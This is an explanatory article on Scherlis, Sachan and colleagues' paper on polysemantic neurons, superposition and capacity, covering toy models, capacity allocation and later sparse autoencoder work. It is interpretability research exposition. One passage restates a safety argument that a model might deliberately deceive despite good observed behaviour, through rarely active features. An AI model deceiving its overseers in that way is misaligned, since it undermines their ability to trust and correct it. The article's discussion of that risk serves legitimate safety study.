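# Adam Scherlis on why polysemanticity and superposition matter for interpretability

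## What polysemantic neurons are and why Scherlis and the co-authors studied them

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated things. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) hold that such neurons make a network harder to interpret, and that progress depends on finding out what causes them. Their explanation is that a network has a limited number of dimensions to divide among the things it represents, so some of those things share dimensions.

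Adam Scherlis, Kshitij Sachan and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the paper with Adam Jermyn of the Flatiron Institute and Joe Benton. It came out in October 2022, a few weeks after a much longer paper on the same phenomenon from the AI company Anthropic, and builds directly on that work.

### Reading a network part by part

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a row of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of the previous layer's outputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, and nobody decides what a particular neuron is for.

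Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work that out afterwards. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compares a trained network to a compiled program that never had source code, and says the researcher's job is to recover something like that source code. In this analogy, the weights are the program and the activations are its variables. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Softmax Linear Units* that understanding a weight requires knowing what the activations it connects represent, just as understanding a line of code requires knowing what its variables represent.

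Ideally, each neuron represents one feature, which is a property of the input such as a curve at a certain angle or a dog's snout. Researchers call such a neuron monosemantic. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found many monosemantic neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. One detects cars, and its weights connect it to window and wheel detectors in earlier layers so that windows excite it at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Anyone who knows what the earlier neurons detect can see from the weights how this neuron recognises a car. Olah and colleagues also built curve detectors by setting all the weights by hand, based on their understanding of how the trained ones worked, and the handmade detectors largely mimicked the trained ones.

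However, a network doesn't have to represent a feature with a single neuron. The activations of a layer with 500 neurons are 500 numbers, which together specify a point in a 500-dimensional activation space. Each neuron is one axis of that space, and any other direction is a mixture of neurons in fixed proportions. A network can represent a feature with an axis or with one of these other directions. The axes are special because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives features some tendency to align with neurons during training.

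Researchers need features, whether or not those features align with axes, because activation space is too large to survey any other way. Its volume grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Olah (2023) points out in *Interpretability Dreams*, and the only hope of understanding it is to break it into parts that researchers can think about independently.

None of these researchers has a settled definition of a feature. Scherlis and colleagues call the concept "somewhat fuzzy" and consider only inputs that consist of independent random variables, each of which clearly counts as one feature. A neuron that responds to a combination of those variables is then unambiguously polysemantic.

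The evidence from real networks is less tidy but still strong. Neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle property that the three might share by generating images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

Suppose a large positive weight runs from 4e:55 to a neuron in the next layer. It could mean that cats count as evidence for whatever the later neuron detects, or that cars do, and we can't tell which from the weight alone. The problem is worse if the later neuron is also polysemantic. Olah and colleagues give the example of two connected neurons with five meanings each, where a single weight stands for 25 connections that can't be considered individually. The weights into the car detector were interpretable only because each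 one connected two neurons that had a single meaning.

Neurons like 4e:55 are not rare. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, cites an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations of what each neuron in the language model GPT-2 responds to. The explanation captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, under two per cent. The rest are not necessarily polysemantic, since a neuron also scores badly if it follows no recognisable pattern or if GPT-4 missed the pattern. But the result does show how little of a language model a neuron-by-neuron reading would recover. Chan also cites a study of a small language model in which Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron.

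### The observation and one explanation for it

Superposition is a hypothesis about why neurons are polysemantic. Chan wrote the post because researchers and grantmakers kept treating superposition and polysemanticity as the same thing. A network has features in superposition when it represents more of them than the layer has dimensions, by giving them directions that are not all orthogonal. A layer of ten neurons has only ten mutually orthogonal directions, so an eleventh feature has to overlap with others, and at least one neuron will then help represent more than one feature.

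When the directions of two features overlap, the presence of one makes the other appear slightly present as well. This is called interference, and it can be small because a space with many dimensions has room for exponentially more almost perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones.

Olah and colleagues had already found what looks like superposition in InceptionV1 in 2020. The car detector described above has no counterpart in the next layer, where the network spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs. This cannot be a failure to tell cars from dogs, since the previous layer has a clean car neuron. Their explanation is that spreading the feature saves a neuron, and a later layer can still separate cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together.

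A neuron can also be polysemantic for other reasons. The feature directions may be perpendicular to each other but rotated away from the neuron axes, a possibility that Scherlis and colleagues mention and set aside. The explanation matters because a researcher who finds the right rotation can completely undo a rotated arrangement, whereas no rotation can give eleven features an axis each in ten dimensions. And if superposition lets a network represent more than it otherwise could, removing it should make the network worse.

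Anthropic's experiments with softmax linear units are relevant to that last point. Elhage and colleagues changed a language model's activation function so that large activations suppress small ones, which discourages the network from spreading a feature over many neurons. The neurons became easier to interpret, but the models performed like models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. An extra normalisation step restored the performance. With that step, a person could quickly find a clear interpretation for 60 per cent of neurons, compared with 35 per cent in ordinary models, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the normalisation helped partly by allowing superposition to return through the small activations. They took the results as moderate evidence for the superposition hypothesis, which had little other support at the time.

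### Anthropic's toy models and the Redwood replication

The hypothesis is hard to test on a real network because nobody has a list of the network's features to check against. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they had defined themselves.

The input is a list of n numbers, x, and each number is one feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n numbers into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then tries to reconstruct them:

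h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction the network assigns to one feature, and b is a list of learned offsets. Training minimises the loss, which is the squared error of the reconstruction, with each feature's error multiplied by an importance the experimenters choose. With fewer dimensions than features, the network has to leave some features out or make them overlap.

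A network with one dimension and two equally important features shows why sparsity determines whether features should share a dimension. The network can store only the first feature, or it can store the second as the exact negative of the first, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If the first feature is 0.8 and the second is absent, h is 0.8, the first output is 0.8, and ReLU changes the second output from −0.8 to zero, which is correct. Errors arise only when both features are present. With values of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, h is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0. If each feature appears independently in one input out of a hundred, both appear together in one out of ten thousand, whereas ignoring the second feature would cause an error in one out of a hundred. If both features are always present, sharing the dimension causes an error every time, and the network does better to store only one.

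The trained networks behaved accordingly. With twenty features of decreasing importance in five dimensions, and every feature always present, the network gave the five most important features perpendicular directions and left out the other fifteen. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them, starting with the less important ones and at first in pairs of opposites like the one above. With two dimensions and sparse enough inputs, it fitted in five features, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also varied the sparsity and importance of a single feature and found sharp transitions between three outcomes. The network leaves the feature out, stores it in superposition, or gives it its own dimension. In a further experiment, a network with 40 neurons and 100 sparse input features learned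 to compute absolute values while representing more features than it had neurons, which showed that superposition can be used for computation as well as storage.

Elhage and colleagues showed that ordinary training produces superposition in a toy model when features are sparse and dimensions are few. They did not show that large models do the same, but they expected both superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks. They were much less sure about the pentagons and other geometric figures, which they thought might be specific to the toy model.

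Anthropic had shown its preliminary results to several outside researchers and printed their comments with the paper. Sachan, then a research intern at Redwood, had reproduced one plot from the section on geometry and all the plots in the two sections that establish superposition and its sharp transitions. He also found that the map of the three outcomes looks quite different depending on the activation function, which suggests that some activation functions induce more polysemanticity than others. Elhage and colleagues replied that Redwood's analysis had "significantly advanced our own understanding of the issue". Their acknowledgments also thank Shlegeris, Scherlis and Jermyn for insights into the mathematics of the toy problem, so Scherlis was already working on the question before Anthropic published.

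The Redwood group then studied a slightly different toy model. Anthropic's basic model compresses a list of numbers and recovers it, while Scherlis and his colleagues' model has to compute something. They asked how well a few polysemantic neurons can do the work of a larger number of monosemantic ones.

### How strongly the authors put their case

Scherlis and colleagues want to understand the causes of polysemanticity because it "can make interpreting neural networks more difficult". They cite the 2020 work of Olah and colleagues for this difficulty and do not argue the point themselves. Since different toy models produced different patterns of sharing, they suggest that the choice of architecture might provide "a way to control the extent of polysemanticity in models".

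Olah and Anthropic have made stronger claims. In 2020 Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons "a major challenge for the circuits agenda", the programme of working out a network's algorithms from its weights. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues called the failure to understand the neuron layers inside language models "a major blocker to further progress" and named polysemantic neurons as the underlying issue. In a talk after the toy models paper, Olah called superposition "the challenge for mechanistic interpretability right now" and expected the field's usefulness for safety to depend on whether it is solved.

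These statements rest on an argument about safety that Elhage and colleagues set out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Watching a model behave well is not enough to be confident that it will never deliberately deceive anyone. One would like to go through all of its features and show that those connected with deception play no part in certain circuits. A complete list of features could be as simple as a list of neurons if there were no superposition, but with superposition nobody knows whether the list is complete, and some rarely active direction may produce behaviour that no one has seen. The argument is ambitious, and Olah calls the idea "vague" and "highly speculative" in *Interpretability Dreams*. Scherlis and colleagues do not make this argument; they claim that polysemanticity gets in the way of interpretation, and their paper does not cover what interpretation might then achieve for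 safety.

Shlegeris was even more reserved when he presented the paper on the group's behalf. The group was not sure how important or useful the work was, and for Redwood it felt more like a side project than a core research project. But they suspected that the idea of a limited capacity divided among features captures an important part of what happens when real networks are trained, though what happens in large models is probably much messier. They also thought their results were a helpful addition to Anthropic's account. Finally, they had found it useful to have a very simple network whose polysemanticity they understood thoroughly, because they could use it to test interpretability methods that are supposed to handle polysemantic neurons. This last benefit is the most modest and the easiest to defend, since it holds even if large networks work differently.

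These statements are joint or come from Shlegeris, so it is impossible to tell how far they express Scherlis's personal view. A note at the end of the paper lists who did what. Scherlis worked out the geometry of the arrangements that use every available dimension, proved that the features' shares of capacity cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, and proposed an alternative definition of capacity. Scherlis, Sachan and Shlegeris developed the toy model and derived its expected loss, and Jermyn joined them in solving for the best allocation. Scherlis, Jermyn and Sachan wrote the text. The note credits the general framework, in which training allocates capacity like a budget, to Jermyn, Sachan and Shlegeris, and the numerical work to Sachan. Scherlis's own contribution was thus mostly mathematical, and the framework, the paper's best-known idea, belongs at least as much to the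 co-authors.

No later statement by Scherlis on polysemanticity is known. The forum comments on information theory in *All of Adam Scherlis's Comments + Replies* do not discuss it. A 2024 paper with Belrose, cited in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), is about gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks.

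## October 2022: the capacity explanation of polysemantic neurons

In Anthropic's toy model, each feature ended up with a whole dimension, part of one, or none. Scherlis and colleagues call the fraction of a dimension that a feature gets its capacity, and they treat training as dividing a fixed total capacity among the features. They spend most of their paper working out the best division in a network simple enough to solve by hand. A forum reader later found errors in several formulas. The errors didn't affect the conclusions, and the fourth version of the paper, from March 2025, corrects them.

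### Capacity and its upper limit

The network's weights give each feature i a vector wᵢ in activation space. The dot product of two such vectors, wᵢ·wⱼ, is zero when they are perpendicular and moves away from zero as they overlap. The capacity of feature i is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. If wᵢ is perpendicular to every other vector, only the term for i is left in the sum and the capacity is 1. Every overlap adds to the denominator and lowers the capacity. A feature that the network leaves out has a vector of length zero, and its capacity counts as 0.

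Two features stored as opposite vectors of length 1 on a line each have a dot product of 1 with themselves and −1 with each other, so each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Three features stored as vectors of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have dot products of −1/2 with each other, so each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In both cases the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, 1 for the line and 2 for the plane.

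Capacity also has a statistical meaning. The dot product of the activations with wᵢ gives a reading of feature i plus interference from other features. If the features are independent and vary equally, Cᵢ is the fraction of the reading's variance that comes from feature i. For the opposite pair, half of the variance is interference.

Elhage and colleagues had already defined a slightly different form of the same quantity, which they called "dimensionality". In their experiments, its values seemed to add up to the number of dimensions whenever the network packed its features efficiently. Scherlis proved that the total can never exceed the number of dimensions, D, whatever the weights are. The reason is roughly as follows. Each of the N features has a list of dot products with all N features. If this list is scaled to length 1, the feature's capacity is the square of its own entry. Because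 the feature vectors have only D dimensions, all the lists lie in a D-dimensional subspace of the N-dimensional space of possible lists. The size of a feature's own entry is therefore at most the length of the projection of that feature's unit axis vector onto the subspace, and the squares of these lengths over all N axes add up to D.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Because total capacity is fixed, giving one feature more leaves less for the others. A feature's marginal return is the rate at which the loss falls as its capacity increases slightly. If one feature has a higher marginal return than another, the network can lower its loss by moving a little capacity to it from the other. In the best allocation no such move can help, so all the features that share dimensions must have equal marginal returns. Any feature with a lower return must have a capacity of 0, and any feature with a higher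 return must have a capacity of 1, since no feature can use more than a whole dimension.

Sharing capacity between features is worthwhile only if their returns are diminishing as well as equal. Suppose two features each have half of a dimension and their returns are equal. If returns diminish, a feature that gains capacity benefits less from further capacity, while the one that loses it benefits more, so any shift away from the even split increases the loss. If returns increase, the feature that gains capacity benefits more from further capacity, so a small shift leads to more shifts until one feature has a capacity of 1 and the other has 0.

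This reasoning doesn't depend on the exact formula for capacity, and it explains Anthropic's observation that features often have a capacity of exactly 0 or 1. But it doesn't show which kind of returns a given network has. To find out, Scherlis and his coauthors needed a network whose loss they could write as a function of capacity.

### A network that adds up squares

Their network receives N independent numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and has to compute a weighted sum of their squares:

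y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + … + v_N x_N²

Each input is a feature, and vᵢ is its importance. The network has D neurons. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output is the sum of the neurons' activations plus a constant. With one neuron per feature, the task is trivial. With fewer neurons, some may have to handle several features. For example, a neuron that takes in x₁ + x₂ produces x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂. The task requires the two squares, but the 2x₁x₂ term is an error.

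Once the constant has its best value, the average loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum on the left concerns true correlations. The correct answer rises and falls with xᵢ² in proportion to vᵢ, and this sum penalizes the network if its output follows xᵢ² too weakly or too strongly. The sum on the right concerns what the paper calls "hallucinated" correlations, which arise when overlapping vectors make the output vary with products such as x₁x₂ that have no effect on the correct answer.

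The balance between the two depends on k, the kurtosis of the inputs, which is the average of x⁴. Sparsity raises k because a feature that is usually zero but still has a variance of 1 must take large values when it appears, and the fourth power magnifies them. For a feature that appears with probability p and is then uniformly distributed around zero, k = 1.8/p. A feature that is always present has k = 1.8, and one present in a tenth of inputs has k = 18. When k = 18, errors on the squares have a weight of 17 and errors on the products have a weight of 2, so it is worth accepting some hallucinated correlations to get more of the squares right.

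The marginal return makes this precise. For any given capacity there is a best length for the vector wᵢ, and with that length the return is

2 [(k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]²

Capacity appears only in the denominator, multiplied by k − 3, so the return falls as capacity grows when k is above 3 and rises when k is below 3. For a feature of importance 1, the return falls from 144.5 at zero capacity to 2 at full capacity when k = 18, and rises from 0.32 to 2 when k = 1.8.

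The threshold, k = 3, is the kurtosis of a normal distribution. A uniform feature has this kurtosis when it is present 60 per cent of the time. If features are present more often than that, the best allocation gives whole dimensions to the most important features and leaves out the others. At exactly 3, returns to capacity are constant, so sharing dimensions still has no benefit when features differ in importance. When they are equally important, every way of dividing the full capacity gives the same loss.

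### Six features in three neurons

Suppose there are six features and three neurons. Each feature is present in 10 per cent of inputs and uniformly distributed when present, so k = 18. Five of the features have importance 1, and the sixth has importance V. All the capacity is worth using, so the total used is 3.

If V is also 1, each feature gets a capacity of 0.5. If V rises to 1.5 while the capacities stay the same, the sixth feature's marginal return is 14.4, compared with 6.4 for each of the others. The network can then reduce its loss by moving capacity to the sixth feature, which lowers that feature's return and raises the others'. The returns meet at about 7.5, when the sixth feature has a capacity of about 0.74 and the others have about 0.45 each.

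The best allocation for other values of V follows in the same way:

| Importance V of the sixth feature | Capacity of the sixth feature | Capacity of each of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 or less | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 2.125 or more | 1 | 0.40 |

When the sixth feature's importance is below about 0.18, even the first small amount of capacity is more useful for representing the other five features, so the network ignores the sixth. At an importance of 2.125 or more, the sixth feature has a dimension to itself and the other five share the remaining two. Raising its importance further doesn't change any feature's share.

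If all six features were always present, the intermediate rows would disappear, because the sixth feature would get nothing for V below 1 and a whole dimension for V above 1. Greater sparsity widens the range in which features share, but mostly at the lower end. As k grows without limit, the value of V below which the sixth feature gets nothing falls towards zero, while the value above which that feature gets its own dimension only rises from 2.125 to 2.5. In this model, a sufficiently important feature always gets its own dimension, however sparse the inputs are.

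Scherlis and colleagues plot the sixth feature's capacity against its importance and sparsity. They call the plot a phase diagram, after the charts physicists use to show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas. Where features are dense, a sharp line separates "ignored" from "own dimension". The line ends where k = 3 and all features are equally important. Beyond that point is a widening region where features share dimensions and capacity changes gradually. They say this resembles a second-order phase transition in physics, but they also list differences and doubt that the analogy goes very deep.

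They then trained small networks to check the calculation, and the results matched. Their general shape stayed the same when ReLU or GeLU, a smoothed ReLU, replaced squaring in both the network and the task. This is useful support because real networks use functions like these, and the formulas hold only for squares. But all the networks tested had six independent features and three or five neurons, and features in real data are often correlated.

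### Small blocks and large blocks

Capacities don't fully determine how hard the neurons are to interpret. Two networks can give every feature the same capacity and still arrange the vectors differently.

Scherlis asked which arrangements use all the capacity, so that the total is exactly D. The simplest has D perpendicular vectors and leaves out every other feature. At the other extreme, all the features share all the dimensions, and their vectors are spread evenly across all directions. Each vector's squared length is then proportional to its feature's capacity, and the shorter vectors lie closer together to keep the arrangement balanced. Benton proved that any division of capacity is possible in this way, as long as each share is between 0 and 1 and the total is D.

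Between these extremes, the space can split into perpendicular subspaces, each with its own group of features, called a block, spread evenly within it. Features interfere only with others in their own block. The capacities within a block add up to the number of dimensions in its subspace, which is a whole number. The pair of opposite vectors on a line is a block of two features in one dimension, and the three vectors at 120 degrees are a block of three in two dimensions. A feature with its own dimension is a block of one. The paper proves that every arrangement with a total capacity of exactly D consists of blocks like these, up to a rotation of the space and a reordering of the features.

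This matters for interpretability because a rotation can line up the subspaces with the neurons. Suppose six features form three pairs of opposites. A suitable rotation puts each pair along one neuron's axis. Every neuron is still polysemantic, but it responds to only two features, so a researcher can study the pairs one at a time. In the worked example with V = 1.5, no smaller group of the six features has capacities that add up to a whole number, so all six must belong to a single block, and the neurons mix many features under any rotation.

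The quadratic network puts all its shared features in one large block, but Anthropic's model often arranges features in opposite pairs. When Elhage and colleagues trained it with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, these pairs kept the average number of dimensions per feature close to 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity. Individual features also clustered at other fractions, such as 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. Scherlis and colleagues found the same pattern in their phase diagram of Anthropic's model, where capacity is "stuck" near 1/2 across a large region. They also found that with six features in three dimensions, Anthropic's model kept a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other, which never happens in the quadratic network.

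"Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks" attributes the difference in block size to the lengths of the vectors. In one large block, the network can divide capacity freely, but the capacities then fix the vectors' relative lengths. This doesn't hurt the quadratic network, because the lengths that minimise its loss are proportional to capacity anyway. Small blocks restrict the division of capacity, since the capacities in each block must add up to a whole number, but the network can scale the vectors in one block without affecting the others. That freedom seems to be useful in Anthropic's model, which has to recover each feature separately instead of producing a single sum. Elhage and colleagues suggest that separate blocks also help by preventing many features from interfering at once. Neither explanation is proved, but the contrast shows that two networks under similar pressure to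 share dimensions can differ greatly in how readable they are.

Scherlis also proposed a second definition of capacity, which stretches the space so that the vectors are evenly spread before measuring each feature's share. By this measure, nearly every arrangement uses the full D dimensions, including many that fall short by the original definition. However, a small change in the weights can make the measure jump. The results for the quadratic network are essentially the same under both definitions, and the authors left open which would be more useful in realistic models.

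### Whether training could avoid sharing

If diminishing returns cause polysemantic neurons, changing the returns might remedy them. In the forum thread under Shlegeris's summary of the paper, a reader suggested training a network normally and then fine-tuning it with a loss under which returns no longer diminish for the features it has learned.

Sachan replied that this was a key question and that the link between diminishing returns and polysemanticity should hold beyond the toy model, but the authors had no general way to define capacity across different architectures and loss functions. A term that rewards increasing returns to capacity needs formulas for capacity and its effect on the loss, which exist for the quadratic network but not for a language model.

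Sachan thought that adjusting the architecture of a large language model might reduce its polysemanticity, but could possibly make it perform worse. Greater sparsity had increased polysemanticity in every model the group examined, so Sachan suspected a fundamental connection between sparse features and diminishing returns. If that is right, sharing neurons among features is the best policy whenever the features are sparse and similar enough in importance, and a network that can't do this will perform worse.

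Another reader asked how to test whether networks trained on real data follow the theory. An unidentified co-author answered that the method should work layer by layer, since anyone who knows the features can calculate the marginal return for each. The co-author said the main difficulty was finding the features, because the natural ones are much less clear in complicated networks.

The reader who had asked about changing the returns proposed a way around this. One could search for a single troublesome feature, such as the combination of image pixels whose returns diminish most steeply, rather than list every feature. One could then adjust the loss to flatten that feature's returns, train again and repeat. Alternatively, one could remove the least important feature from the inputs and repeat until the network had a dimension for each remaining feature. The reader acknowledged that either procedure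 would be very slow in anything but a toy network.

A co-author encouraged the reader to try it but expected a problem even in networks whose true features are known. The return to capacity is not a linear function of a feature's vector, so a mixture of several features can have a higher return than any of them alone. A search guided by returns might therefore identify a heavily polysemantic mixture as a feature.

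## From 2022 to 2026: extracting features with sparse dictionary learning

According to a co-author of the capacity paper, the main obstacle to testing its theory on real networks was finding the features. From late 2022, several groups tried to recover features from the way neurons activate together, leaving the network and its polysemantic neurons unchanged.

### Why researchers left the neurons alone

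Elhage and colleagues had described three ways to deal with superposition: build networks without it, find the feature directions in an ordinary network after training, or combine the two. Anthropic tried all three. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Monosemanticity* why they gave up on building networks without superposition. They had trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

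For example, suppose exactly one of four equally likely features is present, each feature determines which word comes next, and the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the network predicts the next word with certainty in a quarter of cases and splits its probability evenly among three words in the rest. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the network always splits its probability evenly between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though nothing is in superposition.

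This example uses cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models. With squared error, which Scherlis and colleagues used, a monosemantic solution can be as good or better. Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would make a language model fully monosemantic. That counts against the remedy Scherlis and colleagues had hinted at, controlling polysemanticity through the choice of architecture.

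An older line of research, disentanglement, also tries to separate what a network has mixed together. Researchers typically train a model that generates images or other data, and try to make each axis of its internal space control one major factor, such as rotation, lighting or gender. Elhage and colleagues point out that the axes of such a space have no special status to begin with, so training has to give them one. In a layer of neurons, the activation function already gives the axes a special status, so polysemantic neurons are unexpected there.

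The two problems also differ in how many things there are to separate. Disentanglement researchers usually assume that a few important variables explain the data, and they look for no more factors than the space has dimensions. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a network represents a great many features that are each rare and unimportant but matter a lot together. If every feature needed its own axis, the network would have to discard most of them. Elhage and colleagues suggest that superposition may be a major reason disentanglement is difficult.

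### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for finding these extra directions is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to understand. They run the larger network over a great deal of text and record the activations of one layer, x, for each word or word fragment. In Bricken and colleagues' version, the SAE then computes

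f = ReLU(A(x − b) + a)

x′ = Bf + b

The first line is the encoder, which turns the activations into a longer list of numbers, f, most of which should be zero. The second line is the decoder, which is trained to rebuild the activations from that list. The matrix A holds the encoder's weights, and a and b are learned offsets. Each column of the matrix B is a learned feature, represented as a direction in activation space, and the corresponding number in f is how much of that direction to add. The larger network may or may not use these features.

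Training minimises

|x − x′|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, often called the L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. Every direction has length 1, since otherwise the SAE could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the numbers in f smaller.

The capacity paper's example of three vectors at 120 degrees to one another shows how this can work. Suppose two neurons represent three features along these directions, and only the first feature is present, with a value of 0.8. Suppose also that the encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder, with no offsets. The dot products with the activations are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the SAE recovers the values of all three features exactly from two neurons.

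The three directions add up to zero, so the lists 1.8, 1, 1 and 0.8, 0, 0 produce exactly the same activations, and reconstruction alone cannot distinguish them. The penalty favors the second list, because its numbers add up to 0.8 rather than 3.8. But if the first two features are both present, with values of 0.8 and 0.5, this encoder returns 0.55 and 0.1. The method therefore works best when features rarely occur together, which is also when it is worthwhile for a network to share dimensions.

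Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE over more powerful algorithms for sparse dictionary learning, partly because it can handle very large datasets and partly because it is weaker. A stronger algorithm might recover information that the network itself cannot extract, whereas an SAE's encoder closely resembles one of the network's own layers.

### From toy data to language models

In December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, of the AI safety company Conjecture, tested the method on artificial activations in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They made up twice as many features as dimensions, with some features more common than others and some correlated. The SAE recovered the feature directions almost exactly. This surprised them slightly, since any directions that give a good sparse reconstruction also give a low loss, whether or not they are the true ones.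 The result held over an almost tenfold range of penalties, and also when the SAE had up to eight times as many learned features as true ones.

In a real network there are no known features to compare with, so Sharkey and his co-authors proposed indirect checks. One was to train SAEs of different sizes and see whether they agree. There is only one correct set of features among many incorrect ones, so all SAEs that are large enough should find the same set. They did on the toy data, but on a small six-layer language model, different SAEs often learned quite different features. The researchers suspected that the SAEs were too small or hadn't trained for long enough, but they also considered that real activations might contain no consistent features.

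The results on language models soon improved. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, focusing mainly on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. To score a learned feature, they had GPT-4 describe the texts that activate it and GPT-3.5 predict its activations on new text from the description alone. In the early layers, the learned features scored far better than single neurons, random directions and the directions found by standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last one.

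Some learned features also affected the model's predictions as expected. One responded only to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict the "s" that follows in a word like "let's". But the SAEs lost a good deal of information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations of one layer in the smaller model with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. They also looked for an abrupt change in the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, which might appear if the activations had one correct decomposition, but the trade-off was smooth.

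Bricken and colleagues published the most detailed study in October 2023. They trained SAEs of many sizes on eight billion activation vectors from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, and focused on one SAE with 4,096 learned features. One of these features responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the text on which the feature is active, and 98 per cent of the text on which it is strongly active. No single neuron responds in a similar way. The neuron that correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone studying the model one neuron at a time would have missed the Arabic feature.

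Adam Jermyn, a co-author of the capacity paper who had by then joined Anthropic, tested whether such cases are typical. He scored a random sample of neurons and learned features without knowing which were which. The scores went up to 14 and partly reflected how well a single explanation fitted both the texts that activate a unit and the words it makes more likely. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about them, and 12 for learned features.

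The 4,096 learned features also accounted for much of what the layer does. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction harmed the model's predictions 21 per cent as much as deleting the layer's output did. An SAE with 131,072 learned features, trained with a weaker sparsity penalty than some other runs, reduced this to 5.5 per cent. Bricken and colleagues warn against reading too much into these numbers, because some learned features may still be polysemantic when weakly active.

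Bricken and colleagues found that some features split into more specific ones in larger SAEs. An SAE with 512 learned features had one for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. In the SAE with 4,096, it had split into three, one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. They conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, often in tight clusters, and that SAEs of different sizes show it at different resolutions. But they say that under some theories the "correct number of features" may not be a meaningful idea.

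In 2024, researchers scaled SAEs up to OpenAI's GPT-4 and, in Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, to Claude 3 Sonnet (Paulo and Belrose, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*). In April of that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named applying SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals.

The design of SAEs also changed. The L1 penalty makes an SAE underestimate how strongly a feature is present. For example, if the correct value is 2 and the loss is the squared error plus the value itself, the loss is lowest at 1.5. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version meant to avoid side effects like this. Another popular version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations.

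### What the capacity paper contributed

The capacity paper had little visible influence on the method. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge wrote that Anthropic's toy models, and the strategy Elhage and colleagues drew from them, had inspired their work. Their report doesn't mention the capacity paper. Cunningham and colleagues don't cite it either, although they thank Jermyn for feedback on a draft. Bricken and colleagues do cite it, as a "mathematical framework" for thinking about monosemanticity and polysemanticity, in their survey of work on when and why superposition occurs. They credit other work for the use of SAEs.

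Both lines of work use kurtosis, apparently independently. In the capacity paper, the kurtosis of the inputs determines whether features should share dimensions. Cunningham and colleagues found that learned features with higher kurtosis were slightly easier to interpret, though they report the correlation as 0.24 in their text and 0.15 in their table. They took the idea of using kurtosis from separate mathematical work on finding sparse directions. They also reasoned that interference from many features adds up to a nearly normal distribution, so a real feature should stand out by its occasional very large values.

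The clearer connection is through people. Anthropic acknowledged that Redwood's analysis had improved its understanding of the toy models, which led to the work on SAEs. Jermyn then became one of five core contributors to *Towards Monosemanticity*, helping draft the text and analyse how features split. The capacity paper is therefore part of the background to SAEs, but none of its results went into their design. An SAE's loss has no term for capacity, and the method only requires that features be sparse and correspond to directions.

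### Do SAEs find a definite list of features?

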